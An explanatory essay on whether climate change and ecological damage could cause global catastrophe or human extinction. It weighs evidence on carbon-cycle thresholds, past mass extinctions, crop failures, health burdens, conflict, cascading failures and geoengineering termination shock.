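*Global Carbon Budget 2026*, an annual account of the world's carbon, gives the modern rate of carbon release. People are releasing carbon at least ten times as fast as natural processes did in the Palaeocene–Eocene event, and perhaps twice as fast as in the end-Permian. The gap with the end-Permian rate is small enough that imprecise dating could explain it. The modern total would still be about 15% of the Palaeocene–Eocene release and 4% of the end-Permian one.

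### Rothman's threshold

Rothman proposed a way to compare slow ancient events with a fast modern one, using the ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12 in carbonate rock. Living things take up carbon-12 more readily than carbon-13, so when carbon from organic matter returns to seawater as carbon dioxide, the carbonate that forms there contains relatively less carbon-13. From the size and duration of each shift in this ratio, he calculated how much carbon the ocean had gained as a fraction of the inorganic carbon it already held.

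Large disruptions of the carbon cycle seemed to approach a maximum rate. Rothman explains this limit by the small amount of organic matter that normally sinks and becomes rock. If that burial stopped completely and the carbon returned to the water, the extra supply would equal about 23% of the normal input. Anything faster requires an additional source of carbon or an unstable cycle. Four of the Big Five extinctions exceeded the limit, and the end-Permian exceeded it about fivefold.

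For releases that last much less than 10,000 years, the ocean has no time to adjust, so their total size matters and their speed does not. Rothman finds the critical size by running the limiting rate for 10,000 years. The ocean takes about 140,000 years to replace its inorganic carbon, and he assumes that a release grows steadily from zero, which halves the total:

critical fraction = 0.23 × 10,000 ÷ (2 × 140,000) ≈ 0.0082

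The ocean holds about 38,000 billion tonnes of inorganic carbon, so the threshold is about 310 billion tonnes. Rothman assumes an uncertainty of 50% either way, which gives a range of 155 to 465 billion tonnes.

By 2017 the ocean had taken up about 155 billion tonnes of human carbon, the bottom of that range. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* puts the ocean's uptake in 2025 at 3.2 billion tonnes. At that pace the total would reach 310 billion tonnes around 2065 and 465 billion early in the next century. The dates could be somewhat earlier, because *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists have revised the ocean's share of the uptake upwards. Deep cuts in emissions would slow the uptake, and in the strictest scenario Rothman examined, the total in 2100 stayed just below 310 billion tonnes.

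Rothman says in an account by MIT, his university, that crossing the threshold would make the carbon cycle unstable and hard to predict, with consequences that would take about 10,000 years to play out. In *Characteristic disruptions of an excitable carbon cycle* (2019), he argued that a strong enough push sets off a large disturbance that the cycle then drives by itself. On that view, a brief human release of carbon could have roughly the same potential to set off such a disturbance as weaker volcanic releases that lasted far longer.

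The record only moderately supports this idea. Eight of the 31 events clearly exceeded the speed limit, and four of those caused no mass extinction. One of these four was the Palaeocene–Eocene event, whose rate almost equalled that of the end-Ordovician extinction. Rothman suggests that its carbon may have come from methane, which is so poor in carbon-13 that a much smaller release would explain the isotope shift. If the carbon was volcanic, as Gutjahr proposes, the release would have been larger and the event would be a clearer exception to the idea.

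Gandhi and colleagues found that the threshold in Rothman's model depends on how much carbon enters and for how long, and hardly on the shape of the pulse. This strengthens the case for treating two centuries of emissions as a single lump. However, it is not an independent test, because they used his equations and parameters unchanged. They also simulated the eruptions of the Columbia River basalts in North America, about 16 million years ago. A release of 50,000 billion tonnes was enough to trigger a large disturbance in the model, yet no major extinction occurred at the time. A disrupted carbon cycle may therefore be common in mass extinctions without being enough to cause one. The modern threshold is also an extrapolation, because every event in the database lasted far longer than a century.

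### Does warming cause mass extinction?

The 2022 longtermist review of climate risk concludes that the geological record is reassuring, because neither great heat nor rapid warming has caused ecological disaster since the start of the Cretaceous, 145 million years ago. The review accepts that climate change was linked to such disasters before then, and discusses the theory that ecological and geographical conditions peculiar to that earlier period were responsible. Kemp and colleagues disagree, arguing that climate change had a role in all five great extinctions and that today's carbon release is faster than any in the geological record.

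Their statement about the five extinctions is defensible, but it covers both warming and cooling. *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* (2023) classes the end-Ordovician and late Devonian crises as carbon-burial events, which usually go with cooling. The other three involved carbon release, but an asteroid triggered one of them, the end-Cretaceous. That leaves the end-Permian and end-Triassic as close precedents for greenhouse warming. Both are older than the Cretaceous, which is consistent with the review.

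Rothman's paper gives a possible reason why the modern ocean withstands disturbance better. From about 220 million years ago, plankton with chalky shells spread through the open sea, and their remains built up on the deep sea floor. When the water turns acidic, this chalk dissolves and neutralises some of the acid. Since these plankton spread, disturbances of the carbon cycle have become shorter and smaller.

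This is less reassuring for present-day warming, because chalk takes thousands of years to buffer the ocean against added carbon. The Palaeocene–Eocene release was slow enough for much of that buffering to keep up, whereas people are adding carbon within a few centuries. Species also had longer to migrate or adapt. The event is therefore good evidence that a planet 5 °C warmer can support abundant life, but not that a rise of 5 °C in two centuries would be harmless.

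It also began in a world that was already hot and had no large ice sheets, whereas today's species evolved in a cool one. A 2026 study, *Transitions between persistent climate–carbon regimes coincide with elevated Phanerozoic biosphere vulnerability*, develops the idea that crises may depend on the state of the climate as well as the size of the shock.

Kemp and colleagues warn that this century's emissions may surpass past triggers of mass extinction. The speed of those emissions supports the warning less than it first appears, because a fast release can still be too small to do what a slow, enormous one did. The warning also relies partly on Rothman's threshold, which is uncertain. *Thresholds of temperature change for mass extinctions* sets a separate limit of 5.2 °C and calculates that the world would reach it around 2100, but under a coal-heavy scenario that modellers have since dropped.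 The evidence supports a real chance of severe ecological damage from fast warming, but it does not show that the warming now in prospect would cause a sixth mass extinction on its own.

A mass extinction would not necessarily include humans. Many species that went extinct lived in a narrow range of water temperature or oxygen, whereas humans live in almost every environment on land. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all of these environments, or leave the survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. But counting species losses understates harm to individuals. If 99% of people died, *Homo sapiens* would still appear as a surviving species in the later fossil record.

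### Ice ages, eruptions and asteroids

Over a million years, cold may be harder for civilisation to survive than heat. For most of the past million years, ice ages have returned about every 100,000 years, paced by small changes in the Earth's orbit and tilt. At the coldest point of the last one, about 21,000 years ago, the planet was about 6 °C colder than before industrialisation, sea level was about 120 metres lower, and thick ice covered Canada and Scandinavia. The people who survived it were foragers, and no farming civilisation has yet lived through such a period.

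Researchers disagree about when the next ice age would begin without human interference. In 2025, Stephen Barker and colleagues matched the shapes of past glacial cycles to changes in Earth's orbit, and their results imply a start about 10,000 years from now. Ganopolski's 2016 model gave about 50,000 years. Emissions delay the start because extra carbon dioxide keeps northern summers warm enough to melt the winter's snow. Current policy implies a delay of 100,000 years or more, which would still leave time for several ice ages within a million years. Stefanie Talento and Ganopolski found in 2021 that emitting three trillion tonnes of carbon, the top estimate of what could be recovered from fossil fuels, would most likely keep the northern continents free of large ice sheets for half a million years. A civilisation could prevent a single ice age by emitting far less carbon, if it still had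 fuel to burn.

Eruptions and asteroid impacts do not follow such a schedule. The average intervals in the table come from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). The last column is one million years divided by the interval.

| Event | Average interval | Expected number in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Eruption of over 1,000 km³ | 17,000 or 1.1 million years (rival estimates) | 59 or 0.9 |
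| Asteroid at least 1 km wide | 500,000 years | 2 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km wide | 6 million years | 0.17 |
| Flood basalt, such as the Siberian Traps | 32 million years | 0.03 |

Humans survived the supereruption of Toba, in Sumatra, 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it nearly wiped out our ancestors, but sediments in East Africa show no severe volcanic winter, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it. An asteroid one kilometre wide would probably not threaten the species either. Impacts that throw up enough dust to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once in 15 million years, so the chance of one in the next million years is roughly 6%. Astronomers have already found most of the large asteroids near the Earth, and a lasting civilisation could try to deflect one.

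### What past survival says about natural risk

Lists like this may leave out hazards that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the risk from how long humans have survived. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt). Our species is at least 200,000 years old. Its chance of lasting that long would have been one in ten at a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, and about one in a million at 1 in 14,000. The natural risk is therefore probably below 1 in 87,000, and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

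| Record of survival | Yearly risk probably below | Almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (oldest date that is secure) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (fossil from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

This calculation may understate the risk, because if humans had died out, nobody would be here to do it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if the risk had been high, most survivors would have developed science early and would look back on a short history. In their simplest model, correcting for this bias less than doubles the bounds. The bias becomes serious only if science could not have arisen much sooner than it did, which they think implausible. The lifespans of other mammal species and of extinct human species are less open to this bias, and they also fit the bounds.

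These are upper bounds, and over a million years even the lowest is not very reassuring. Humanity would have about a 32% chance of lasting that long at a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000, and a 1 in 100,000 chance at a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000. The actual risk may be far lower, since humans are numerous, widespread and able to eat almost anything, but the survival record cannot prove it.

The calculation also applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Of the 200,000 years, fewer than 100 included nuclear weapons and about 250 included heavy use of fossil fuels, so the long record provides almost no evidence about the risk from either. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention a suggested 1% chance of 20 °C of warming as an example of a new risk. That figure looks far too high given current estimates of emissions and recoverable fuel, but even if this risk is overstated, the bound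 does not cover other modern dangers.

People have also made some natural hazards more dangerous. Air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The bound still partly limits how high estimates of these risks can plausibly go. Anyone who claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year would need to explain how modern conditions have raised the old risk at least 14-fold, or at least 870-fold if the tightest bound is right.

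## Projected harm to food, health, ecosystems and peace

Under current policy the world will warm by roughly 3 °C by 2100, which would leave the planet habitable. The risk of a global catastrophe then depends on how the warming would affect harvests, health, ecosystems and relations between states. The effect on harvests matters most, because few others could kill hundreds of millions of people within a few years.

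### How crop models work

Process-based crop models simulate a field day by day. The virtual plants absorb sunlight, use it to grow leaves and grain, and draw water and nitrogen from the soil. They develop faster as temperatures rise, so a hot season leaves less time for the grain to fill. Extra carbon dioxide helps most crops, including maize, use less water. It also speeds photosynthesis in wheat and rice, but has little effect on photosynthesis in maize.

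Statistical models of crop yields fit a curve to decades of weather and harvest records instead of simulating how plants grow. Wolfram Schlenker and Michael Roberts found in 2009 that US maize yields rise with temperature up to about 29 °C and fall steeply above it.

The two kinds of model can give different results for the past as well as the future. *Predicting spatial and temporal variability in crop yields* compares them on US maize. Climate explains 42% of the year-to-year variation in yields in process-based models, 51% in a regression and 93% in a machine-learning model. The last figure may be higher because the older methods miss a lot, because a very flexible model has fitted some of the noise, or both.

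A review of crop simulations, *Response of Wheat, Maize, and Rice to Changes in Temperature*, puts the average yield loss at 4.2% for each 1 °C rise in maximum temperature, before counting any benefit from rain, carbon dioxide or adaptation. Individual studies can project much larger losses. In *The impact of 1.5 °C and 2.0 °C global warming*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2022) ran the output of five climate models through a process-based crop model and then a model of world trade. In their simulations, global maize yields barely changed at 1.5 °C of warming but fell by 10.8% at 2 °C. A drop of 11 percentage points over half a degree is several times steeper than the review's average, even allowing for land warming faster than the globe.

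### Simultaneous harvest failures

Countries can normally cover a bad harvest by importing food or drawing on stocks. That becomes harder if several major exporters fail in the same year. In 2018 Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues estimated the chance that the four largest maize exporters, the United States, Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine, would all lose more than 10% of their production in a given year. The chance is close to zero today but rises to 7% at 2 °C of warming and 86% at 4 °C. At 7% a year, the chance of at least one such year in a decade is about 52%.

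Kemp and colleagues cite this result as a reason for concern, but they mistakenly say that the four countries grow 87% of the world's maize. The countries supply 87% of maize exports and grow only about half of the world's maize.

The 86% chance is so high because the study measures losses against today's yields, and at 4 °C the average yield would be well below them. If losses were measured against the new climate's averages, four countries with unrelated weather would all fall below them only one year in sixteen. So the figure mostly describes a permanent decline, which farmers and governments would see coming, along with larger swings from year to year. The study also assumed that breeders would make no progress on heat tolerance.

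Other research does support a growing risk of linked failures:

- *Increased probability of hot and dry weather extremes during the growing season* finds that growing seasons that were both very hot and very dry became more common between 1980 and 2009 for all four staple crops studied, with an increase of up to six times for wheat.
- *Larger-scale ocean-atmospheric patterns drive synergistic variability and world-wide volatility of wheat yields* links wheat losses in many countries to the same warm oceans, and finds that synchronous losses have become more frequent in the past two decades.
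- *Weather Extremes Shock Maize Production*, a review focused on Africa, cites an estimate that the yearly chance of harmful weather in every maize breadbasket at once rose from 0.8% to 1.1% between 1961 and 2016.

The last increase is modest, and harmful weather does not always ruin a crop.

Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua (2026), in *Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events*, used soil moisture to estimate a 52% chance of at least one drought between 2026 and 2099 that hits a record-shattering share of the world's maize land, under intermediate emissions. High emissions raise the chance only to 60%, though individual climate models range from 32% to 100%. Without long-term changes in soil moisture, the chance would be seven to eleven times lower. Moderately extreme droughts in several regions at once would be enough to cause such an event,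 so a country that plans only for its own worst drought could be unprepared for a less severe one that also hits its suppliers.

### Why food per person may still rise

These results seem to clash with projections that people will eat more on average. The 2022 longtermist review of climate risk concluded that food consumption per person would be higher than today even at 4 °C of warming. It relied on a 2021 study by Michiel van Dijk and colleagues, which pooled published projections and found that, with climate change included, world food demand would grow by 30% to 62% between 2010 and 2050. The projected change in the number of people at risk of hunger ranged from a 91% fall to a 30% rise.

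Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions. Tigchelaar's team held farming technology constant and raised the temperature. Food projections assume that technology improves and that farmers can plough more land, switch crops and trade. A hypothetical example shows how much the rate of improvement matters. Suppose climate change cuts yields by 25% over the next 50 years while the population grows by 25%. If better seeds and methods raise yields by 1.5% a year, food per person ends up about 26% higher than today. If they raise yields by only 1% a year, it ends up slightly lower.

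The optimistic projections therefore depend partly on half a century of steady progress. That seems reasonable to expect if the world stays organised, since yields of the main cereals have risen for decades. But a world recovering from a nuclear war could not rely on seed companies or fertiliser plants, so steady progress would be unlikely.

Recent work suggests that adaptation reduces crop losses from warming but does not eliminate them. In 2025, Andrew Hultgren and colleagues analysed harvests from more than 12,000 regions, including how farmers had responded to heat. They estimated that each additional degree of global warming cuts food production by about 120 calories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. They projected that by the end of the century, adaptation and rising incomes would offset about a third of the losses under high emissions, but only about an eighth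 under moderate emissions. Minoli, Jägermeyr and colleagues were somewhat more hopeful in *Global crop yields can be lifted by timely adaptation of growing periods* (2022). In their simulations, promptly changing sowing dates and crop varieties raised yields by about 12%.

The losses also fall unevenly. Heikonen, Heino and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change threatens crop diversity at low latitudes*, mapped the climates in which 30 major crops now grow. Warming of 2 °C would put 10% to 31% of current production at low latitudes outside its suitable climate, and 3 °C would put 20% to 48% outside it. Farther from the equator, farmers could grow a wider range of crops than they do now. Average food production worldwide could therefore rise while people go hungry in countries that cannot afford to import food from the north.

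In an emergency, people could also eat much of the grain now used for other purposes. Emily Cassidy and colleagues calculated in 2013 that 36% of the world's crop calories go to animal feed and another 9% to biofuels and other industrial uses. But someone would have to take the grain from livestock farmers and fuel companies and deliver it to people with little money, and past famines have often happened while food was available nearby. If the world lost 10% or 20% of its harvests, there would probably still be enough food to survive, and the death toll would depend mainly on politics.

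### The human climate niche

In 2020, Chi Xu, Timothy Kohler and colleagues found that human population density has peaked in places with a mean annual temperature of around 13 °C for thousands of years. They called this the "human climate niche", borrowing "niche" from ecology, where it means the conditions a species needs. Kemp and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, add that the most productive centres of the economy are still concentrated in places with that climate.

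The projection that two billion people will live in places averaging above 29 °C by 2070 comes from this work, which assumed high emissions and fast population growth. A 2023 follow-up led by Timothy Lenton used more moderate assumptions. With 2.7 °C of warming and 9.5 billion people, about two billion would still live in such places by the end of the century. Limiting warming to 1.5 °C would cut that to about 400 million.

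Critics question what the niche measures. People settled where rivers, soils, harbours and trade routes were good, and later where empires and industries drew or moved them, so the peak at 13 °C may owe a lot to history. Singapore averages nearly 28 °C and is one of the richest places on Earth. An annual average also doesn't show how hot the hottest week is, and extreme heat is what kills people. Radley Horton and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2021 that researchers cannot judge habitability from global thresholds alone, and should also study how particular communities earn a living and adapt.

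Defenders can answer that the pattern has lasted through very different societies, which makes pure accident unlikely, and that Singapore's wealth pays for its air conditioning. The niche estimate is probably best treated as a count of people who will face conditions that almost nobody has experience managing, not as a forecast that two billion people will die or move.

### Economic damage

Economists estimate climate damage in two main ways, and the results differ about fivefold. *Bottom-up* models add up separate harms. A 2019 model by Jun'ya Takakura and colleagues covers nine, including river floods, lost harvests, deaths from heat and the cost of cooling. Bottom-up models estimate the damage from 4 °C of warming at roughly 5% of world output. *Top-down* models use statistics to compare how countries' economies have performed in warmer and cooler years, then use the results to project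 future losses. Some find losses of around 25%.

Much of the gap depends on whether heat reduces the *level* of output or its *growth*. If a hot year destroys part of a harvest and the next year is normal, the loss occurs once. If heat also slows investment or learning, the loss compounds. An economy growing by 2% a year becomes 4.4 times as large in 75 years. If warming cuts growth to 1.6%, it becomes 3.3 times as large, a loss of about 25%. It is hard to tell a small permanent effect on growth from a temporary one in historical data.

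Top-down results can also depend heavily on data from a single country. In 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz projected in *Nature* that past emissions had already committed the world to a 19% loss of income by mid-century. Other researchers then found anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan. Excluding the country cut the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%, and the paper was retracted in December 2025. The corrected figure is still large and matches the 2015 estimate by Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel.

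The 2022 review favours the bottom-up models, partly because recent research covers warming up to 4.4 °C in some detail, but acknowledges that they omit tipping points, conflict, and effects on growth and technological progress. Kemp and colleagues report that the effects of adding tipping points to such models have ranged from a 10% chance of doubling the social cost of carbon (the damage done by emitting one more tonne) to an eightfold rise in the ideal carbon price.

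Neither method is much use for judging existential risk. Both assume that underlying economic growth continues whatever the climate does, so even a 25% loss leaves people several times richer than today. World output is also a poor measure of survival. Farming accounts for about 4% of it, so a naive model could count the loss of half the world's food as a 2% fall in output. The models show that moderate warming would probably not make the average person poorer than today if institutions hold, but they cannot show whether institutions would hold.

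### The burden on health

In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a panel convened by the medical journal, published a comparison of 17 threats, including climate change. It measured each in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.

For every threat, the Commission modelled a plausible best case and a plausible worst case from 2025 to 2100 and calculated the difference in health loss between them. World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes this difference as the health loss that policy could still change. For climate change, the best case was about 1.8 °C of warming and the worst was 4.4 °C, and the difference was 1.89 billion DALYs, according to the Spanish news agency Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la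 salud humana antes de 2100* (2026). Covid-19 caused the loss of about 500 million DALYs, so the difference is equivalent to nearly four such pandemics spread over 75 years.

| Threat | Avoidable loss, 2025–2100 (billion DALYs) |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 |
| Climate change | 1.89 |

These burdens overlap, so they can't be added together, as Dockrill explains in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (2026). Relying partly on forecasters, the Commission attributed "extinction potential" this century to only two threats, nuclear war with famine and the malicious use of AI. Its definition of a threat was broad enough to include both obesity and nuclear war, as Anderson reports in *Is The World Ending?* (2026).

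The climate figure could be too high or too low. Its worst case of 4.4 °C is much hotter than current policy implies. If harm rose in proportion to warming, warming of 2.8 °C instead of 1.8 °C would add about 0.7 billion DALYs, which is below the one billion the Commission required for its list. But the estimate counts only direct harms that researchers can measure now, such as extreme heat and air pollution. It leaves out drought, displacement and mental illness, and the losses would continue after 2100.

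The Commission's estimate works out at about 25 million DALYs a year, which is plausible for what it covers. *Beyond the 1.5°C planetary boundary* reports that heat caused 11.7 million DALYs in 2019. WHO's *Climate change is a growing health emergency, Lancet Countdown warns* (2026) summarises a separate annual review, which found that heat-related deaths and drought are increasing faster than they were a decade ago.

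Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that about 4 °C of warming would cause 83 million temperature-related deaths by 2100. That toll would be comparable to the Second World War's, though spread over 80 years, and about a tenth of the 800 million deaths that would count as global decimation.

Kemp and colleagues cite the IPCC's finding that 50% to 75% of the world's people could face life-threatening heat and humidity by the end of the century. The underlying research counts anyone exposed to at least 20 such days a year, and about 30% of people already were when it was published in 2017. Most of them survive because they rest, drink and find shade. Heat is most likely to cause mass death when it coincides with another hazard, as in Kemp and colleagues' example of a cyclone that destroys power lines just before a deadly heatwave.

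### Ecosystems and the future of farming

Climate change is one of several pressures on ecosystems, and responses to one can worsen another. In *Widespread land-use change may be caused by adaptation to climate-induced yield reductions*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) modelled how farmers would respond to falling yields under a medium-low emissions scenario. In the projection, cropland expanded by about 1.2 million square kilometres, or 8%, largely at the expense of forests, grasslands and pastures, so the food supply held up partly through the loss of wild habitat.

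The best-known attempt to measure these pressures together is the *planetary boundaries* framework, which Johan Rockström, Will Steffen and colleagues proposed in 2009. They picked nine processes that keep the Earth stable and set a limit for each, based on conditions during the 12,000 years in which farming societies developed. The limit for climate is 350 ppm of carbon dioxide. The limit for species loss is ten extinctions per million species per year, and the present rate is at least ten times that.

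Katherine Richardson and colleagues found in 2023 that humanity had crossed six of the nine planetary boundaries: climate, living nature, land clearance, fresh water, nitrogen and phosphorus pollution, and synthetic substances such as plastics. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's 2025 Planetary Health Check added ocean acidification as a seventh, leaving only the ozone layer and airborne particles within their limits.

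Scientists set each planetary boundary at the cautious end of a range of uncertainty, so crossing one means leaving conditions known to be safe, not necessarily triggering abrupt change. Some ecologists doubt that global limits make sense for processes that work locally. Barry Brook and colleagues argued in 2013 that land ecosystems probably have no planetary tipping point, because continents are poorly connected and each ecosystem responds differently to the same pressure. The death of a forest in Brazil, for example, affects forests in Siberia only through the climate. If this argument is right, loss of nature would tend to add up gradually rather than set off a sudden worldwide collapse.

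Pollinator loss is the most studied way that environmental collapse could end farming. Losing every pollinator would be a health disaster, but farming would continue. About three-quarters of the leading food crops benefit from animal pollinators, but wheat, rice and maize do not need them. Marcelo Aizen and colleagues calculated in 2009 that losing every pollinator would cut total crop production by 3% to 8%. Matthew Smith and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the resulting shortage of fruit, vegetables and nuts would cause about 1.4 million extra deaths a year, mainly from heart disease and other conditions linked to poor diet.

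Disease in uniform crops is a more plausible cause of a sudden shock. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the US maize crop because most of the country's maize shared a genetic trait that made it vulnerable. Breeders solved the problem within about a year by switching to other seed, but the loss of wild relatives and traditional varieties is slowly reducing the alternatives available for future outbreaks.

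The 2022 review considers the risk of ecosystem collapse ending world agriculture to be minimal. In 2018, Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza judged most of the nine planetary boundaries unlikely to pose an existential risk, but made exceptions for climate change, fresh water and ocean acidification. All three involve self-reinforcing feedbacks and long delays. They also directly affect food and water supplies, and shortages could lead to conflict.

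The evidence on farming in this century favours the review. Some of the world's most productive farmland is in countries that cleared nearly all their original forest centuries ago. The same evidence is much weaker over a million years, because farming still depends on living soil, a stable water cycle and new genes for breeding, and a loss that takes 10,000 years to matter would not appear in any harvest record.

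### War

Researchers have disagreed for about two decades about the link between climate and civil war. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel combined 60 studies in 2013 and found that conflict between groups was 14% more frequent when temperatures were one standard deviation hotter or rainfall was one standard deviation more extreme. Halvard Buhaug and colleagues argued in 2014 that this result came from how the studies were selected and combined, and they found no consistent effect in their own reanalysis.

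In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues asked 11 experts from different sides of the dispute how much climate affects armed conflict. The experts agreed that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century, but that poverty, weak government, inequality and recent violence had all mattered more. They estimated a 13% chance that climate would substantially increase the risk at 2 °C of warming, and a 26% chance at about 4 °C.

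Poor countries that depend on farming tend to be most at risk of climate-related conflict. Kemp and colleagues add that climate may be a stronger factor where ethnic conflict already exists. But Courtland Adams and colleagues showed in 2018 that the research was biased towards countries that were already violent and easy to study, which makes it hard to learn why most hot, dry years pass peacefully.

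War between great powers might threaten the rest of the world, which civil wars rarely do, but hardly anyone has studied how climate change would affect it. According to the 2022 review, the most likely route from climate change to war between countries is that failing harvests lead to civil conflict, which then draws in a neighbour. The review finds climate change an implausible cause of war between the United States and either Russia or China. It finds climate change a more plausible cause of war between India and either Pakistan or China, but expects other causes to matter much more even there.

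Recent events partly support this. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025, India suspended its treaty with Pakistan on sharing the Indus river system, and the two countries fought for four days in May. The attack started the crisis, and water was a means of retaliation. A drier river would make the same retaliation more dangerous. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine caused by smoke from a nuclear war could kill more than two billion people if the war were between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion if it were between the United States and Russia. A very small increase in the chance of such a war could therefore cause more expected deaths than all of this century's heatwaves.

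Kemp and colleagues mapped where such dangers might overlap. They combined areas projected to average above 29 °C by about 2070 with an index of fragile states, and marked the capitals of nuclear powers and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs. Many of the hottest areas are in countries that are unstable today. The researchers acknowledge that the index is a rough proxy because it measures present fragility, and a state can strengthen or collapse in 50 years. The map shows places to worry about but does not estimate how likely trouble is.

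### How failures spread

In a *cascade*, one failure causes others, as happened in the world rice market in 2007 and 2008. The rice harvest was good, but rising prices for wheat and fuel made several exporting governments fear a shortage, and that fear was the main cause of the shortage that followed. The governments restricted sales, importers rushed to buy, and the price of rice roughly tripled within months.

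A simple formula shows why connections matter so much. Suppose each failure causes *r* further failures on average, and each of those does the same. One initial shock then leads to

total failures = 1 + r + r² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

as long as *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.5, one failure becomes two. If *r* is 0.9, it becomes ten. At 1 or above, the failures keep spreading until there is little left to break. Stocks, spare capacity and cooperative neighbours reduce *r*, while panic and export bans raise it. Nobody has measured *r* for the world's food, energy or financial systems, and it probably changes from one crisis to the next.

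Supply chain disruptions could also reduce harvests. *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas* models the loss of fertiliser, pesticides and machinery. Halving all inputs would cut world maize production by more than 25% and wheat production by about 20%. The study does not cover weather shocks, but a war or financial crash that interrupted the fertiliser trade during a drought would combine these losses with those from the drought.

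Kemp and colleagues regard such "synchronous failures" as the usual form of a global crisis, citing the financial crash of 2007–2008 as an example. They expect trouble to begin in one region and spread to larger scales. Networks connected through a few dominant hubs are especially vulnerable. Trade also lets a country import food when its own harvest fails. Because the same links absorb many small shocks but spread large ones, the modern world may suffer fewer famines than past societies and still be at greater risk of a very large one.

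The most systematic attempt to map these links is a 2021 paper by Catherine Richards, Richard Lupton and Julian Allwood. They collected 41 empirical studies that connected climate change and food insecurity with death, conflict or emigration, which they used as signs of societal collapse. They drew the findings as a *causal loop diagram*. Each arrow shows that a change in one factor raises or lowers another, and thicker arrows have more evidence behind them. Where arrows form a loop, a problem can make itself worse. For example, conflict disrupts farming, and the resulting hunger can prolong the conflict.

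The map shows that researchers have observed many of the individual links in the modern world, but not that the links would connect on a global scale. A study of drought and migration in one country and a study of migration and violence in another do not together provide evidence that drought would cause violence in either. The map also gives no probabilities, so it is not a forecast of collapse. It was intended as groundwork for models that could estimate them.

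Climate shocks could also weaken the effort to deal with climate change. Laurie Laybourn, James Dyke and colleagues call this "derailment risk". As disasters multiply, governments spend more on repairs and relief, voters turn to more immediate worries, and countries quarrel over migrants and food. Emissions then fall more slowly, which brings more disasters. The argument also applies to other dangers, since a government struggling with floods and debt can give less attention to pandemics or arms control.

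The historical evidence for derailment is mixed. The Covid-19 pandemic left many poor countries with debts that limited their spending on clean energy. But after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union responded to the gas shortage by installing wind and solar power faster, even as some members briefly burned more coal. A crisis can speed up the shift to clean energy when the same measures address both the crisis and climate change. Derailment is most likely when the two compete for money, as when a country must choose between rebuilding a port and closing a coal plant.

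### Solar geoengineering as a latent risk

Solar geoengineering, an emergency response to warming, could create a new danger. Aircraft would release reflective particles, or a gas that forms them, into the stratosphere to send some sunlight back to space. Volcanic eruptions show that this can cool the planet. In 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines ejected about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two. Wake Smith estimated in 2020 that deliberate spraying would cost about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling, which several countries could afford alone.

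The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, while the carbon dioxide stays for thousands of years. Spraying therefore masks the warming and has to continue for as long as the extra carbon dioxide remains. If a programme masking 1 °C of warming stopped, much of that warming would return within a decade or so, about three times as fast as the planet is warming now. This rapid warming, which researchers call *termination shock*, would leave farmers and wild species very little time to adjust.

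It is a latent risk, because it does no harm until something else goes wrong. In 2013 Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra called the worst case a "double catastrophe". Kemp's fictional example is a nuclear war that stops the spraying, and a severe pandemic could have the same effect. A study by Aaron Tang and Kemp, summarised by Kemp and colleagues, concludes that spraying might make the typical outcome better than under unchecked warming but the worst outcomes more severe.

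Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that the risk of termination shock has been exaggerated. Because the particles linger, a break of a few months would do little harm. Many countries would have the means and a strong motive to restart a halted programme, and they could keep spare aircraft in several places. Termination shock would therefore require both a large amount of hidden warming and a disaster severe enough to stop every capable country from flying for a long time.

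That reply is convincing for strikes, sabotage and political quarrels, but it does not cover a disaster that large, which is the case that matters most here. The danger grows with the amount of warming that spraying hides and the number of years it must continue. A temporary programme that lowered peak warming by half a degree while people removed carbon from the air would add little risk. A programme that replaced emissions cuts might have to run for millennia without a long interruption, which no industrial enterprise has done.

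### Whether the missing path is reassuring

No published study traces a complete path from climate change or ecological damage to human extinction. Authors agree on this but draw opposite conclusions from it. The 2022 review looked for such a path, found that the direct effects of plausible warming fall far short of extinction, and considered the indirect routes under-researched but fairly unlikely. Kemp and colleagues reply that scientists have barely looked for one. They cite a survey of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 189 (9%) discussed extreme impacts or systemic risks such as famine and conflict. None of the 14 special reports the IPCC had published by 2022 was about catastrophic climate change.

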